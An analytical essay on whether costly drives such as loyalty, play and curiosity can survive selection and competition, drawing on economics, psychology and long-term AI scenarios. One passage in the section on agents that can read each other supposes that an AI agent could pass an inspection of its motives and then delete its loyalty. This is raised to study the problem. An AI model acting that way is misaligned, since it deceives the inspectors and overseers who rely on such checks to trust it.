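In most of the cases so far, an agent that calculated well enough would not need the drive. Trust may be an exception. If a friend asks how many boxes there are before agreeing to help you move house, you may wonder whether you could rely on them for anything bigger. People who help without calculating first seem safer to depend on, so they may attract better partners. An agent might then do better by caring about its friends than by working out what they are worth to it, and selection for usefulness would favour agents that care. This is probably the best argument that usefulness can protect a sincere drive.

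### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will not sue, and Smith, knowing this, will take the briefcase. But if Smith knows that a theft would make Jones angry enough to sue whatever it costs him, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones benefits from being ready to act against his own interest, and he seldom has to do so because his readiness deters thieves.

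Frank explains guilt and love in a similar way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner even when nobody could catch them, and someone in love is less likely to leave when a richer suitor appears. These feelings bring no benefit unless other people can tell who has them, so Frank's explanation depends on signs that are hard to control, such as a blush or a change of voice.

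He also worked out what happens when reading those signs takes effort. Suppose two cooperators paired together get 4 units each, and two defectors, who cheat whenever they can, get 2 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defectors always do better when nobody can tell the types apart, so cooperators die out. If everyone can tell them apart effortlessly, cooperators choose each other and the defectors die out instead.

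Now suppose that checking a partner uses up 1 unit. A cooperator who checks gets 4 − 1 = 3, while one who doesn't check gets 4h on average, where h is the proportion of cooperators. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if h is below 75%. Below that level, cooperators check and get 3 while defectors, left to pair with each other, get 2, so cooperators become more common. Above it, cooperators stop checking and defectors exploit them. The population settles at 75% cooperators, so sincere feeling survives alongside a permanent minority of cheats.

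The argument is weakest in its reliance on signs such as blushing. A defector that learned to blush convincingly would do best of all, so selection would favour it. People also may not be very good at reading the signs. In 1993 Frank and two colleagues found that people who had talked for half an hour predicted each other's cheating better than chance, but *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports that students who had just chatted in groups of three could not tell who would cheat them in the game that followed.

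### The sealed envelope

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) describes a more recent model that relies less on the signs. In each round, an agent receives an envelope showing how much it would gain by betraying its partner. The agent chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. The partner sees whether the agent looked and what it did, then decides whether to continue. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

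Suppose, for illustration, that the temptation is low in 90% of rounds (p = 0.9) and high in the rest, and that w is 0.9.

| What the agent does | Agent gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | a = 1 | b = 1 |
| Defects when the temptation is low | cₗ = 2 | d = −12 |
| Defects when the temptation is high | cₕ = 30 | d = −12 |

A partnership that nobody breaks off lasts ten rounds on average and gives each side 1 unit a round, so lasting cooperation is worth 10 units to each. An agent that checks how much it could gain by defecting will stay loyal if the gain is 2 units, but defect if it is 30. Even if it promised not to defect, the promise is hard to believe once it has seen the larger number. Its partner has a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit each round and a 10% chance of losing 12, so it can expect to lose 0.3 units a round and would be better off alone.

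An agent that never looks has to compare 10 units with the average temptation, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8. It has no reason to defect in any round, including the rounds in which the envelope contains 30. The partner can trust it completely and gets 10 units. In general, not looking makes the difference when

p cₗ + (1 − p) cₕ ≤ a/(1 − w) < cₕ.

With the other numbers unchanged, this holds when the high temptation is above 10 units and no more than 82. Below 10, even an agent that looks will stay loyal, so the partner needn't mind it looking. Above 82, defecting without looking becomes worthwhile. Betrayal must also harm the partner by more than 9 units, since otherwise the partner would do well enough with an agent that is loyal nine times in ten.

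If partners tolerated looking, an agent that betrayed them only for 30 units would collect 20.5 units on average, twice as much as the loyal agent. But partners who leave at the first look limit it to 3.9. Not looking is therefore beneficial only if enough partners leave this way. Their vigilance might in principle fade, because being ready to leave has no benefit if nobody looks. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance of meeting someone who looks makes vigilance worthwhile.

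They also simulated populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of a. Cooperation without looking often took over in the range the inequality predicts. Universal defection was also stable at every value, so the model shows only that selection can favour this kind of loyalty.

In Frank's model, a lover cannot leave tomorrow, but critics objected that a creature could evolve to be in love today and still leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues assume only that people cannot hide it when they weigh up a decision. This often does show, in hesitation or in the questions people ask, but they accept that nobody has yet established it for love. They predict that people will fall out of love after a permanent change in their prospects, such as sudden success, but not because of a single attractive offer. This makes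 love conditional, like the devotion of Juan, the husband in Railton's example.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible, meaning help from someone who expects nothing in return. But in their model the benefit comes from not looking, and an agent can refrain from looking without caring about anybody. A program might simply lack the code for opening envelopes. An agent could also calculate once that never looking is the best policy and then follow it without any feeling for others. Most people would find this difficult because they would be curious and tempted to look, but love makes it easy not to.

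### Do people trust those who do not check?

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in two online experiments. One person decided whether to give up money to help someone else. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to the helper, who could keep it all or return some. In one experiment, helpers could choose whether to find out exactly how much helping would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long helpers thought about the cost. Some observers learned how the helper had decided, while others learned only the decision. People calculated less when observers would learn how they had decided. Helpers who did not calculate returned more money, and observers trusted them more.

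Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one result from each of 26 online experiments, and 14 held up. Their test of Jordan and colleagues' result used 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's online atlas of replications records it as a failure in the entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that a failure applies only to the single result they tested in each paper.

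*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeats the helping experiment with 1,306 pairs. Each potential helper had 10p and learned that another player had just lost everything to a cheat. Helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and the helper could find out how much before deciding. Then an observer, who also had 10p, chose how much to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the helper decided what share to send back.

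When nobody could see whether they checked, 78% of people looked up the price, compared with 69% when the observer could see. Helpers who had not checked returned 48.7% of the money entrusted to them, while those who had checked returned 43.5%, so not checking was a fairly reliable sign of a better partner. But observers hardly acted on it. They entrusted 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that could easily be chance. Among observers who had understood the rules well, the difference was larger (68.3% against 62.7%) and statistically significant.

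The argument depends on observers rewarding sincerity, and the evidence for that is its weakest part. In the full sample, the reward added less than a penny to what the helper received. The drop in the share of people who checked the price, from 78% in private to 69% in public, is also a problem for the argument. About 9 people in every 100 seem to have left the price unchecked because someone was watching, which is itself a calculation. They would make up nearly a third of those who did not check in public.

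People who refused to help without checking the price returned the least of anyone, 15.7%, so not checking was not by itself a sign of trustworthiness. In further experiments on punishing a cheat, Engeler and Raihani found no good evidence that observers trusted punishers more for ignoring the price. Hoffman and colleagues also drew support from findings that people who decide quickly are more cooperative, but a large *Registered Replication Report* of a well-known experiment of this kind found no sign that time pressure causes cooperation.

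### Preferences that others can see

Economists have asked the same question more generally. In their models, agents do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but fitness determines which preferences spread. A preference for something other than fitness can still win if other agents see it and change their own behaviour in response.

Suppose two agents harvest from the same field, and each unit is worth 12 minus their total harvest. If both care only about fitness, each harvests 4 units worth 4 apiece, and so gets 16. Now suppose one agent also enjoys harvesting for its own sake, as if every unit brought it an extra 3. If its rival knows this, the rival expects a large harvest and cuts its own to 3 units, while the enthusiast harvests 6. Each unit is then worth 3, so the rival gets 9 and the enthusiast gets 18, which is more fitness than the 16 it would get if it pursued only fitness.

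The enthusiast's enjoyment helps only if the rival knows about it. If the rival does not know, it keeps harvesting 4 units while the enthusiast harvests 5.5. Each unit is then worth 2.5, and the enthusiast gets 13.75 instead of 16.

In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that this example is typical. In almost every game, and for almost every way preferences can depart from maximizing fitness, an agent benefits from some degree of departure if others can observe its preferences. This can still hold when others observe them imperfectly. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, the same economists look for general conditions that determine which preferences a population ends up with.

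Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a related conclusion in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which allows agents to have any preferences. When agents cannot see each other's preferences, a stable population must behave like agents in equilibrium who care only about fitness. Preferences that lead to different behaviour tend to disappear. When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable population must achieve the highest average fitness the game allows.

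That second result matters because visible preferences can also do damage. In the field, two enthusiasts would harvest 5 units each and get only 10 each, but an ordinary agent facing an enthusiast would get 9, so enthusiasm would spread and leave everyone poorer. Dekel and colleagues' model allows for a new type that harvested just 3 units when it met its own kind, for 18 each, and behaved like the others when it met them. This type would never do worse than the others and would sometimes do better, so the wasteful population would not be stable.

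These conclusions assume that agents inherit their preferences, meet at random, and respond sensibly to what they know about each other. The models also take the visibility of preferences as given, although agents have an obvious reason to fake them. If a rival wrongly believed that an agent loved harvesting, the agent could harvest 4.5 units and get 20.25, which is more than a real enthusiast gets. Visible preferences are safe from such deception only if they are hard to fake, which Frank's account also requires.

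It also matters whether agents meet at random. Suppose preferences are hidden, and a rare type harvests only 3 units whoever it meets. It gets 18 with a copy of itself and 15 with an ordinary agent, while ordinary agents get 16 with each other. The rare type will therefore do better than ordinary agents if more than a third of its meetings are with copies. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets preferences determine who pairs up with whom, and finds that selection favours agents that prefer their own kind and cooperate well with them. AI agents that could copy themselves and choose their partners might fit these versions better than the original ones.

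### Agents that can read each other

Humans have to guess each other's motives from faces and hesitations. AI agents might be able to examine each other's code, or test a copy of a prospective partner in many tempting situations. If such tests showed what an agent really cared about, the models that assume visible preferences would apply, and sincere loyalty might do better among AIs than it has among humans.

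But inspection might equally make loyalty unnecessary. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a game they play only once, where each would normally do better by cheating. His program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise cheats. It therefore cooperates reliably with its copies without feeling any loyalty to them.

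A contract may also be better than loyalty for both sides. In the envelope game, an agent that defects for 30 units leaves its partner 13 units worse off than if it had cooperated. If the agent could bind itself to pay 13 units in compensation, it would keep 17 and the partner would lose nothing. The agent would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 17 = 2.6 units a round, or 26 over the partnership, compared with 10 for an agent that never looks. The contract replaces loyalty unless enforcing it uses up more than 16 units. Hoffman and colleagues' game has no such payments, an assumption that suits friendship better than trade between machines.

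The result changes if betrayal does more harm than good. If the partner lost 40 units, the agent could not make up the loss out of its 30, so a contract would forbid betrayal. The agent would then get 10 units minus the resources used for enforcement. A partner who could see that the agent was loyal would need no enforcement, so sincerity would win as long as checking a motive used fewer resources than enforcing a contract.

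Sincerity also has an advantage when no contract can cover every situation. An agent that looks after another's data for years will meet situations that neither foresaw and that their rules don't cover. If it cares how things turn out, it may do the right thing anyway. This is a familiar reason for preferring a conscientious employee to one who only follows the handbook, and I think it is the best reason to expect some kind of loyalty to last among AIs.

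Even then, an inspection shows only what an agent is like at the time. An agent that can edit its motives could pass the inspection and then remove its loyalty, which brings back the objection to Frank. An agent that valued its partner for the partner's own sake would not want to make that edit, for the same reason that an agent that loved discovery would refuse to give up its curiosity. An agent with only a habit of loyalty would have less reason to refuse. So inspectors might look for real attachment rather than good behaviour, if they could tell the two apart. Tests on copies of the agent would not be enough, since a well-written rule would produce the same behaviour.

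### From loyalty to play, curiosity and taste

This argument fits loyalty well because others benefit from exactly the part of loyalty that a calculating agent would drop. That is much less true of play, curiosity and taste. If someone gives up a puzzle as soon as they see that it is useless, no partner suffers, so no partner has a reason to avoid them.

Some cases come closer to fitting this pattern. A scientist who wants to know the answer may be more trustworthy than one who wants a publication, because the first has less reason to stop looking once the results are convenient. Listeners may trust a critic who loves music over one who first asks who is paying. But others need the scientist and the critic only to be honest about their subjects. An agent could be honest in this way without any interest in matters its partners never ask about.

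The case for playing for fun is stronger when other people are involved. Few people enjoy tennis with someone who is there only to sell them insurance, so a person who plays for fun will get more invitations. This protects play only among agents who already want to play for fun, since others wouldn't mind the salesman's motive.

A useless pastime could also serve as proof of loyalty. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people contribute to a group so that others will trust them later. Its results hold even if the contribution benefits nobody, because only the sacrifice matters. A group might therefore demand that members spend hours on its music or puzzles, which would keep them doing these things but would not preserve any enjoyment of them.

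Aiming at a benefit can prevent someone from getting it even when no one else is involved. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses states that arise only as by-products of something else. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, and trying to be spontaneous fails by definition. Similarly, Railton's tennis player played worse because he was concerned with winning. Curiosity might work this way if worrying about results distracts a researcher from the problem.

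Some evidence for this comes from human careers. In a 2014 paper, Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues followed 11,320 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Cadets who had come mainly for internal reasons, such as wanting to be an army officer, were more likely to graduate as officers and to stay in the army. Strong instrumental motives, such as getting a better job later, weakened this advantage. The cadets came with their own motives, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. The finding also applies to minds in which one motive interferes with another, and an AI might keep track of its results without being distracted by them.

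### Rewards for what people already enjoy

Psychologists have long studied how one motive can interfere with another. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They asked each child to draw for a visitor. Some children knew beforehand that they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One or two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during ordinary free play and watched the children.

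When no certificate was on offer, children who had earlier expected one for drawing spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who had received one as a surprise and 16.7% for those who had received nothing. Lepper and colleagues thought the first group had come to see drawing as something one does for certificates, and so had less reason to draw without one.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. Their main measure was how much people kept doing an activity when they were free to stop. They expressed each effect as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the typical spread within a group.

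| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) |
|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |
| Unexpected prize or payment | about 0 |
| Expected reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| Expected reward for doing well | −0.28 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person did less of the activity than about two thirds of the unrewarded people. The effects on people's reported interest in the activity were smaller, at −0.15 for rewards for taking part and −0.17 for rewards for finishing. Reported interest matters more to a hedonist, and these smaller effects suggest that rewards reduce people's choice to do something more than their pleasure in it. Payment also did more harm to children than to students.

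Critics thought Deci and colleagues had overstated how generally rewards harm interest. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from a 1994 meta-analysis that the harm was limited and easy to avoid. In 2001 they and Katherine Banko argued that rewards increase people's interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they found harm when people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did, but not when the reward depended on meeting a standard. Steven Reiss and Leonard Sushinsky had suggested in 1975 that a prize may simply distract a child on the day, and that repeated rewards need not have this effect.

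The two sides agree that expecting a prize just for taking part in an enjoyable activity can reduce interest in it. They disagree about rewards for doing it well, the kind that competition would provide. A 2014 review by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford covered 183 studies and more than 200,000 people. It found that people who enjoyed a task did better at it whether or not there were incentives. Enjoyment predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. Enjoyment and reward can evidently coexist in many jobs, though people who love their work may also have chosen jobs they are good at.

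The experiments deal with prizes, whereas an agent that examined its own curiosity might learn only that the curiosity was useful. In a 2014 paper closer to this case, Michal Maimaran and Ayelet Fishbach found that preschool children ate fewer crackers after a story in which the crackers made a child strong or helped a child learn to count than after stories without such a benefit. The children seem to have inferred that useful food could not taste very good. Adults often see that this doesn't follow, and learning why curiosity evolved doesn't usually spoil a puzzle for them.

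### Value capture

A motive can also stay strong while its object becomes narrower. C. Thi Nguyen's account of striving play depends on people being able to drop a goal after playing, and he uses the term "value capture" for what happens when they can't. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their thinking. For example, a person who buys a step counter to become healthier may end up caring about steps, and a researcher who wanted to understand something may end up wanting citations.

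Nguyen draws on Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on the ranking of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to decide what they wanted from a legal education, and schools could pursue different aims. Afterwards, many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen objects that the ranking leaves things out, and also that people who adopt a ready-made value stop adjusting their values to their own lives.

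Numbers also help strangers compare results, and someone with a vague wish to be healthy may do nothing until a step counter gives them a target. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need such measures. His concept doesn't establish how often capture happens, and a person who talks constantly about citations may still love the research.

Jordan Etkin's experiments, published in 2016, suggest that counting alone can make an activity less enjoyable. People coloured in shapes, walked or read, and some of them could see how much they had done. Those who saw the count tended to do more but enjoy it less. Nobody paid them for the extra shapes. Competing AI agents would have good reason to measure their own output, and if their enjoyment worked like that of Etkin's participants, measuring would reduce it.

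### A changed motive and selection from outside

Undermining and value capture are changes in what an individual wants. The child with the certificate, for example, came to treat drawing as a means to an end. Selection for usefulness needn't change any individual's motives, because it works by changing which individuals exist.

The surprise certificate rewarded drawing just as much as the expected one did, yet the children who received it went on drawing. To an animal, reproductive success is even less like a promised prize, because the animal never learns which behaviour was being rewarded. The undermining experiments therefore give little support to the claim that a drive becomes hollow because selection keeps it for its use.

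The findings about promised rewards are more relevant to an agent that knows its drives survive only if they are useful. An AI that expected its owners to delete any interest that brought no income would be more like the child who had been promised a certificate. It might begin to inquire for the sake of the income, although nobody knows whether AI motives interfere with each other as children's do. If agents that love a problem solve it better, as Cerasoli and colleagues' findings might suggest, competition could even select against such interference by favouring agents that still love the problem when they are rewarded for solving it.

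The same distinction applies to training. When developers remove a bonus for novelty and further training makes a language model explore less, this counts as undermining in Lepper's sense only if the model had come to explore for the sake of the bonus. The losses also need different remedies. A person who has stopped drawing may start again once the certificates are gone, if there are still pens to draw with. A population that has lost its idle curiosity through selection has no idly curious members left, so ending the competition would not bring the curiosity back unless someone rebuilt it.

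## Whether costly drives last under competition among AI agents

How fast a population loses its playful or idly curious members depends on how much those drives slow their growth. Suppose one type of agent reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period, while another uses 1% of its growth for play and grows by 9.9%. If they start with equal resources, the player has about 99.9% as much as its rival after one period. The gap compounds, and after about 760 periods the player has half as much.

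The 1% is a net figure, so a drive is at risk only when it uses more resources than it brings in. A taste for novelty that leads a bird to more worms puts the bird ahead, and loyalty that partners can see and reward is also a net gain.

### How much play growth can pay for

By the time the player has fallen to half its rival's size, it has grown about 10³¹-fold, enough to turn one kilogram of machinery into nearly nine times the mass of the Sun. Growth like this has to end, and it may end before the player falls far behind.

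As a rough rule, if an agent gives up a fraction f of its growth, then by the time its rival has doubled D times, the agent's size relative to its rival is

2^(−fD).

The observable universe contains around 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. An agent that started with one kilogram and acquired all of it would have doubled its holdings only about 176 times.

| Share of growth spent on play | Player's size relative to its rival after 176 doublings |
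|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 5% | about 1 in 450 |
| 20% | about 1 in 40 billion |

So growth alone cannot eliminate a drive that uses 1% of an agent's growth, because the matter runs out first. An agent with this drive that started equal to its rival would still end up with nearly a quarter of the matter. If the drive used 20% of its growth, the agent would end up with almost nothing.

If agents can keep what they have after growth ends, the proportions of players and others stay fixed, and players can spend as much as they like on play. If agents wear out and rivals compete to replace them, the players' share keeps shrinking, and growth no longer makes up for the loss. Suppose a million agents fill all the available space, half of them players, and the ratio of players to others keeps shrinking at the same rate as before. On average, fewer than one player would remain by about period 15,000.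 In a population of much less than a thousand, luck would matter more than such a small disadvantage, and the players might even replace the others.

### Minds for hire and work without fun

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways competition could remove much more than play. Both begin with mind uploading, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running it as a program.

In the scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded minds hire specialised modules, made from parts of other uploads, to do their thinking. An upload has little reason to know arithmetic if it can rent a module that does its accounts better. It might then outsource its use of language, and finally decisions about its own life. Uploads that kept these abilities would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals would gradually outcompete them. Eventually, only arrangements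 of modules might remain, with no complete minds among them. Bostrom compares these arrangements to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for humans, since a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel.

He concedes that modules might not work well when separated. If a mathematics module needed a particular language module to work well, minds of roughly human size might remain the most efficient. He sees no strong reason to count on this, because the human mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons.

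In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but their lives consist of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom argues that the comfort some people enjoy today, which may make this scenario seem unlikely to them, is temporary. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly because humans take years to mature and don't especially want as many descendants as possible. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and they would go on copying themselves until income per upload fell too low for frequent copying.

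Colonising space would not prevent this. Even if agents spread in all directions at the speed of light, the territory they gained each year would grow only with the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. After 300 years, their territory would be growing by about 1% a year, and after 3,000 years by about 0.1%.

Bostrom uses "outcompeted" for two outcomes. Playful agents could lose their resources to rivals and die out, or they could survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He thinks even the milder outcome would be a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to agents without such lives. This concern is much weaker for a drive that uses 1% of growth than for one that uses 20%.

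### Changing what pays

One remedy, preventing joyless competitors from arising, would be difficult because even perfectly copied agents would change as they learned, acquired new abilities and combined modules. Bostrom thinks only a completely static society could rule out such changes, and he doesn't want one. Such competitors could also come from people alive today, some of whom would happily give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves.

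He prefers to change which agents succeed by taxing outsourcing and subsidising what he calls eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and still pursue interests for their own sake. In the growth example, the tax could be very low. If half the population plays, taxing the other half's growth at 0.5% and paying the proceeds to the players lets both types grow by 9.95%. If only a tenth plays, a tax of 0.1% is enough.

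Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that agents who cared about play would support it with their own resources. More productive rivals might rob them, openly or by influencing governments. Their preferences, or those of their descendants, might change. And even if a million agents wanted playful beings to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to provide the resources.

A tax in one territory also leaves it competing with other territories. If half its population plays, it grows by 9.95% per period while untaxed, playless territories grow by 10%, and it falls to half their size in about 1,500 periods. Governments that foresaw this might abandon the tax long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent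 machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. He accepts that it could also become a permanent tyranny.

The claim that only a singleton could preserve costly drives depends on rivals being able to exploit their lead. A territory with secure borders could keep its tax even as it fell behind, and at that rate of decline the universe would be fully occupied before it fell very far. Bostrom describes another route, though he thinks it wasteful and dangerous. In a war over resources, agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, and some playful agents could end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. But the winning alliance would then be a kind of singleton.

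### Leisure among the ems

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, also describes a world of competing uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations). Once companies can copy about 1,000 people and make about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware ems run on. Ems would be poor in this sense but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. They would tend to be workaholics, with perhaps 12 hours of work in each subjective day, and would spend their leisure in extremely comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds.

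In a 2016 critique for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's expectation of high-quality entertainment and a comfortable retirement. He also complains that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. The complaint matters to anyone who thinks leisure is valuable only if someone feels it.

Most ems would get little of this leisure. In Hanson's scenario, an em can create a "spur", a copy that does a short task and then ends or retires. Spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take an hour. If an em made 100 one-hour spurs a day, the em and its spurs would live a total of 124 hours, only 12 of them free of work.

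Hanson expects competition to weaken ems' inclinations towards art, sex and parenting without removing any major human capacity, because brains are too complicated to redesign. In this report's terms, these drives would mostly be trimmed. The most entrenched features should last longest, including those that humans share with most mammals, such as play. Ems would show off less than people do because they would be poorer and know each other better, but they might sing together more.

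The em era might also be too short for slow losses to matter. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks and the era would last a year or two. If it doubled every three weeks for two years, an em that gave up 1% of its growth for play would finish with nearly 80% as much wealth as a rival that never played.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed the book and expected something much worse. Hanson quotes and answers him in *Alexander on Age of Em*. Alexander thinks employers would soon remove sexual desire, add stimulants and produce workers who want to think only about the current task. He sees almost no interesting difference between an economy of such workers and an economy of machines.

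Hanson replies that human habits evolved because they helped people compete, so adapting them makes more sense than discarding them. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and people who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and still writes long essays, is the kind of worker an em economy would copy.

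This is a good argument against careless trimming. A break that takes up a tenth of the day is worthwhile if it raises output in the remaining hours by more than about 11%. But an employer could get the same benefit by copying an em just after its break and using the rested copy for an hour. Hanson's scenario already includes such short-lived copies, called spurs, and they could replace much of the rest he expects workers to need.

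A reader commented under Hanson's reply that if an adjusted em could do the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find such adjustments. Another reader asked why ems would have leisure, meaning time to work on things that nobody will buy. Hanson's examples do not give a reason, because they justify mind-wandering only to the extent that it finds something useful, and a better filter could remove the rest.

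Hanson's confidence also rests on ems (copied human brains) being hard to redesign. He expected them to arrive while other AI software was less than halfway to human ability, but AI software has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. Developers can retrain and redesign this software in ways that Hanson thought would be impossible with ems.

### Competing now and playing later

An agent that loves play can wait until the competition is over to play, and if it is patient, it has an excellent reason to do so. By reinvesting everything, it could grow by 10% per period, as fast as its most ruthless rival. After 200 periods, it would be ahead of an agent that had spent 1% of its growth on play all along, and its lead would be about 20 times everything that agent had spent on play.

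Paul Christiano gave this kind of reasoning its name in discussions of AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is roughly that whatever one group does to gain influence over the future, a second group with similar resources can do too, and the second group can decide later how to use that influence. The term comes from game theory, where you can sometimes prove that one player has no winning strategy by showing that the other could have used it first.

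The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the assumption in a 2025 talk. He imagined a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an agent that wants only paperclips. The two could fight, trade and build in the same way until the end, when one would make happy minds and the other paperclips.

Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the parents supply the values and the guard supplies the labour, so the guard need not love the children. Similarly, play could disappear from all the work in an economy and still be the purpose of that work. Playful minds might own machines that never play and spend the proceeds on games. Their love of play would not have to be useful, so competition would not narrow it to what is useful.

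Carlsmith finds this picture strange, and he is not sure that values can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue them. Also, if competition never ends, an agent that keeps putting off play will live exactly like one that never cared about it. Selection would not remove a love of play that never affected behaviour, but it would not protect it from copying errors either.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argues that carrying such values into space would take very few resources. He imagines a race between Eudaimonians, who want to create rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can send probes as fast as the Locusts' with instructions to start creating happy lives only after the most distant reachable galaxies have been settled. These instructions might add one part in a billion to a probe's data, and the data would be a small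 part of its mass.

Shulman suggests that the extra load might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. Even this would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of the real universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race has a limit. The exact figure hardly affects the argument, because a delay a million times as long would still leave the Eudaimonians only 10,000 light years behind.

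Hanson commented that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human. Another commenter raised the harder problem that the Eudaimonians would never have anything left for happy lives if they had to use everything they owned to defend their territory.

### Rivals that want only growth

Some waste in competition harms everyone involved. Two countries in an arms race may both prefer smaller arsenals, and if they can trust each other's promises, they can agree to build fewer weapons. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could solve such problems.

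He worries more about agents that want the race itself, which he, like Shulman, calls locusts. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would have a reason to agree to a slower race. A locust has no such reason, because it wants to burn resources to expand. An agent that was willing to wait to play could copy the locust's strategy only by destroying what it hoped to play with.

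Strategy-stealing can also fail in other ways. An agent may refuse to lie or exploit others, may need to protect fragile humans, or may stop to consider whether its plans are right. Rivals without these constraints gain an advantage. Impatience is also a disadvantage, and Christiano has accepted in discussion that those who care less about the long-term future will control a smaller share of it. People are rarely patient about play, since those who enjoy tennis want to play this week.

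A love of play that an agent keeps for later also has to survive in its successors. If checking the successors uses 1% of the agent's growth, the agent is no better off than the player at the start. A rival that does not mind what its successors value can skip the checks and experiment more boldly. Countries have sometimes had enormous influence through colonies that broke away. But Bostrom suggests that an agent could appoint a copy of itself to oversee any redesign and reverse changes the agent would have rejected. This might use much less than 1% of the agent's growth.

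Much depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this about 80% likely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances to reach resources that others already held. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Others were less sure, since the most efficient large structures might also be easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this.

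He also argues that a locust world might not be empty. Locusts would need spaceships and would have to keep learning, so they would be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is more doubtful that their world would be beautiful, because evolution produced gazelles but factories and missiles are rarely as lovely. He thinks the best futures probably require limits on locust-like values, but he fears that such control could bring tyranny and stagnation.

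### Did competition make these drives?

In a talk he gave in December 2025 and published in January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that fierce competition must destroy human values, since they evolved among animals that competed fiercely for scarce resources. He describes play and curiosity as simple drives that push a learner to try new things. Affection helps animals keep allies, and anger makes them punish cheats. Many mammals have similar drives, so he thinks competing AIs might develop them too.

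Millidge also doubts that competition leaves only one kind of winner. There are many types of plankton, even though they compete for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that when a type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and rarer types gain an advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

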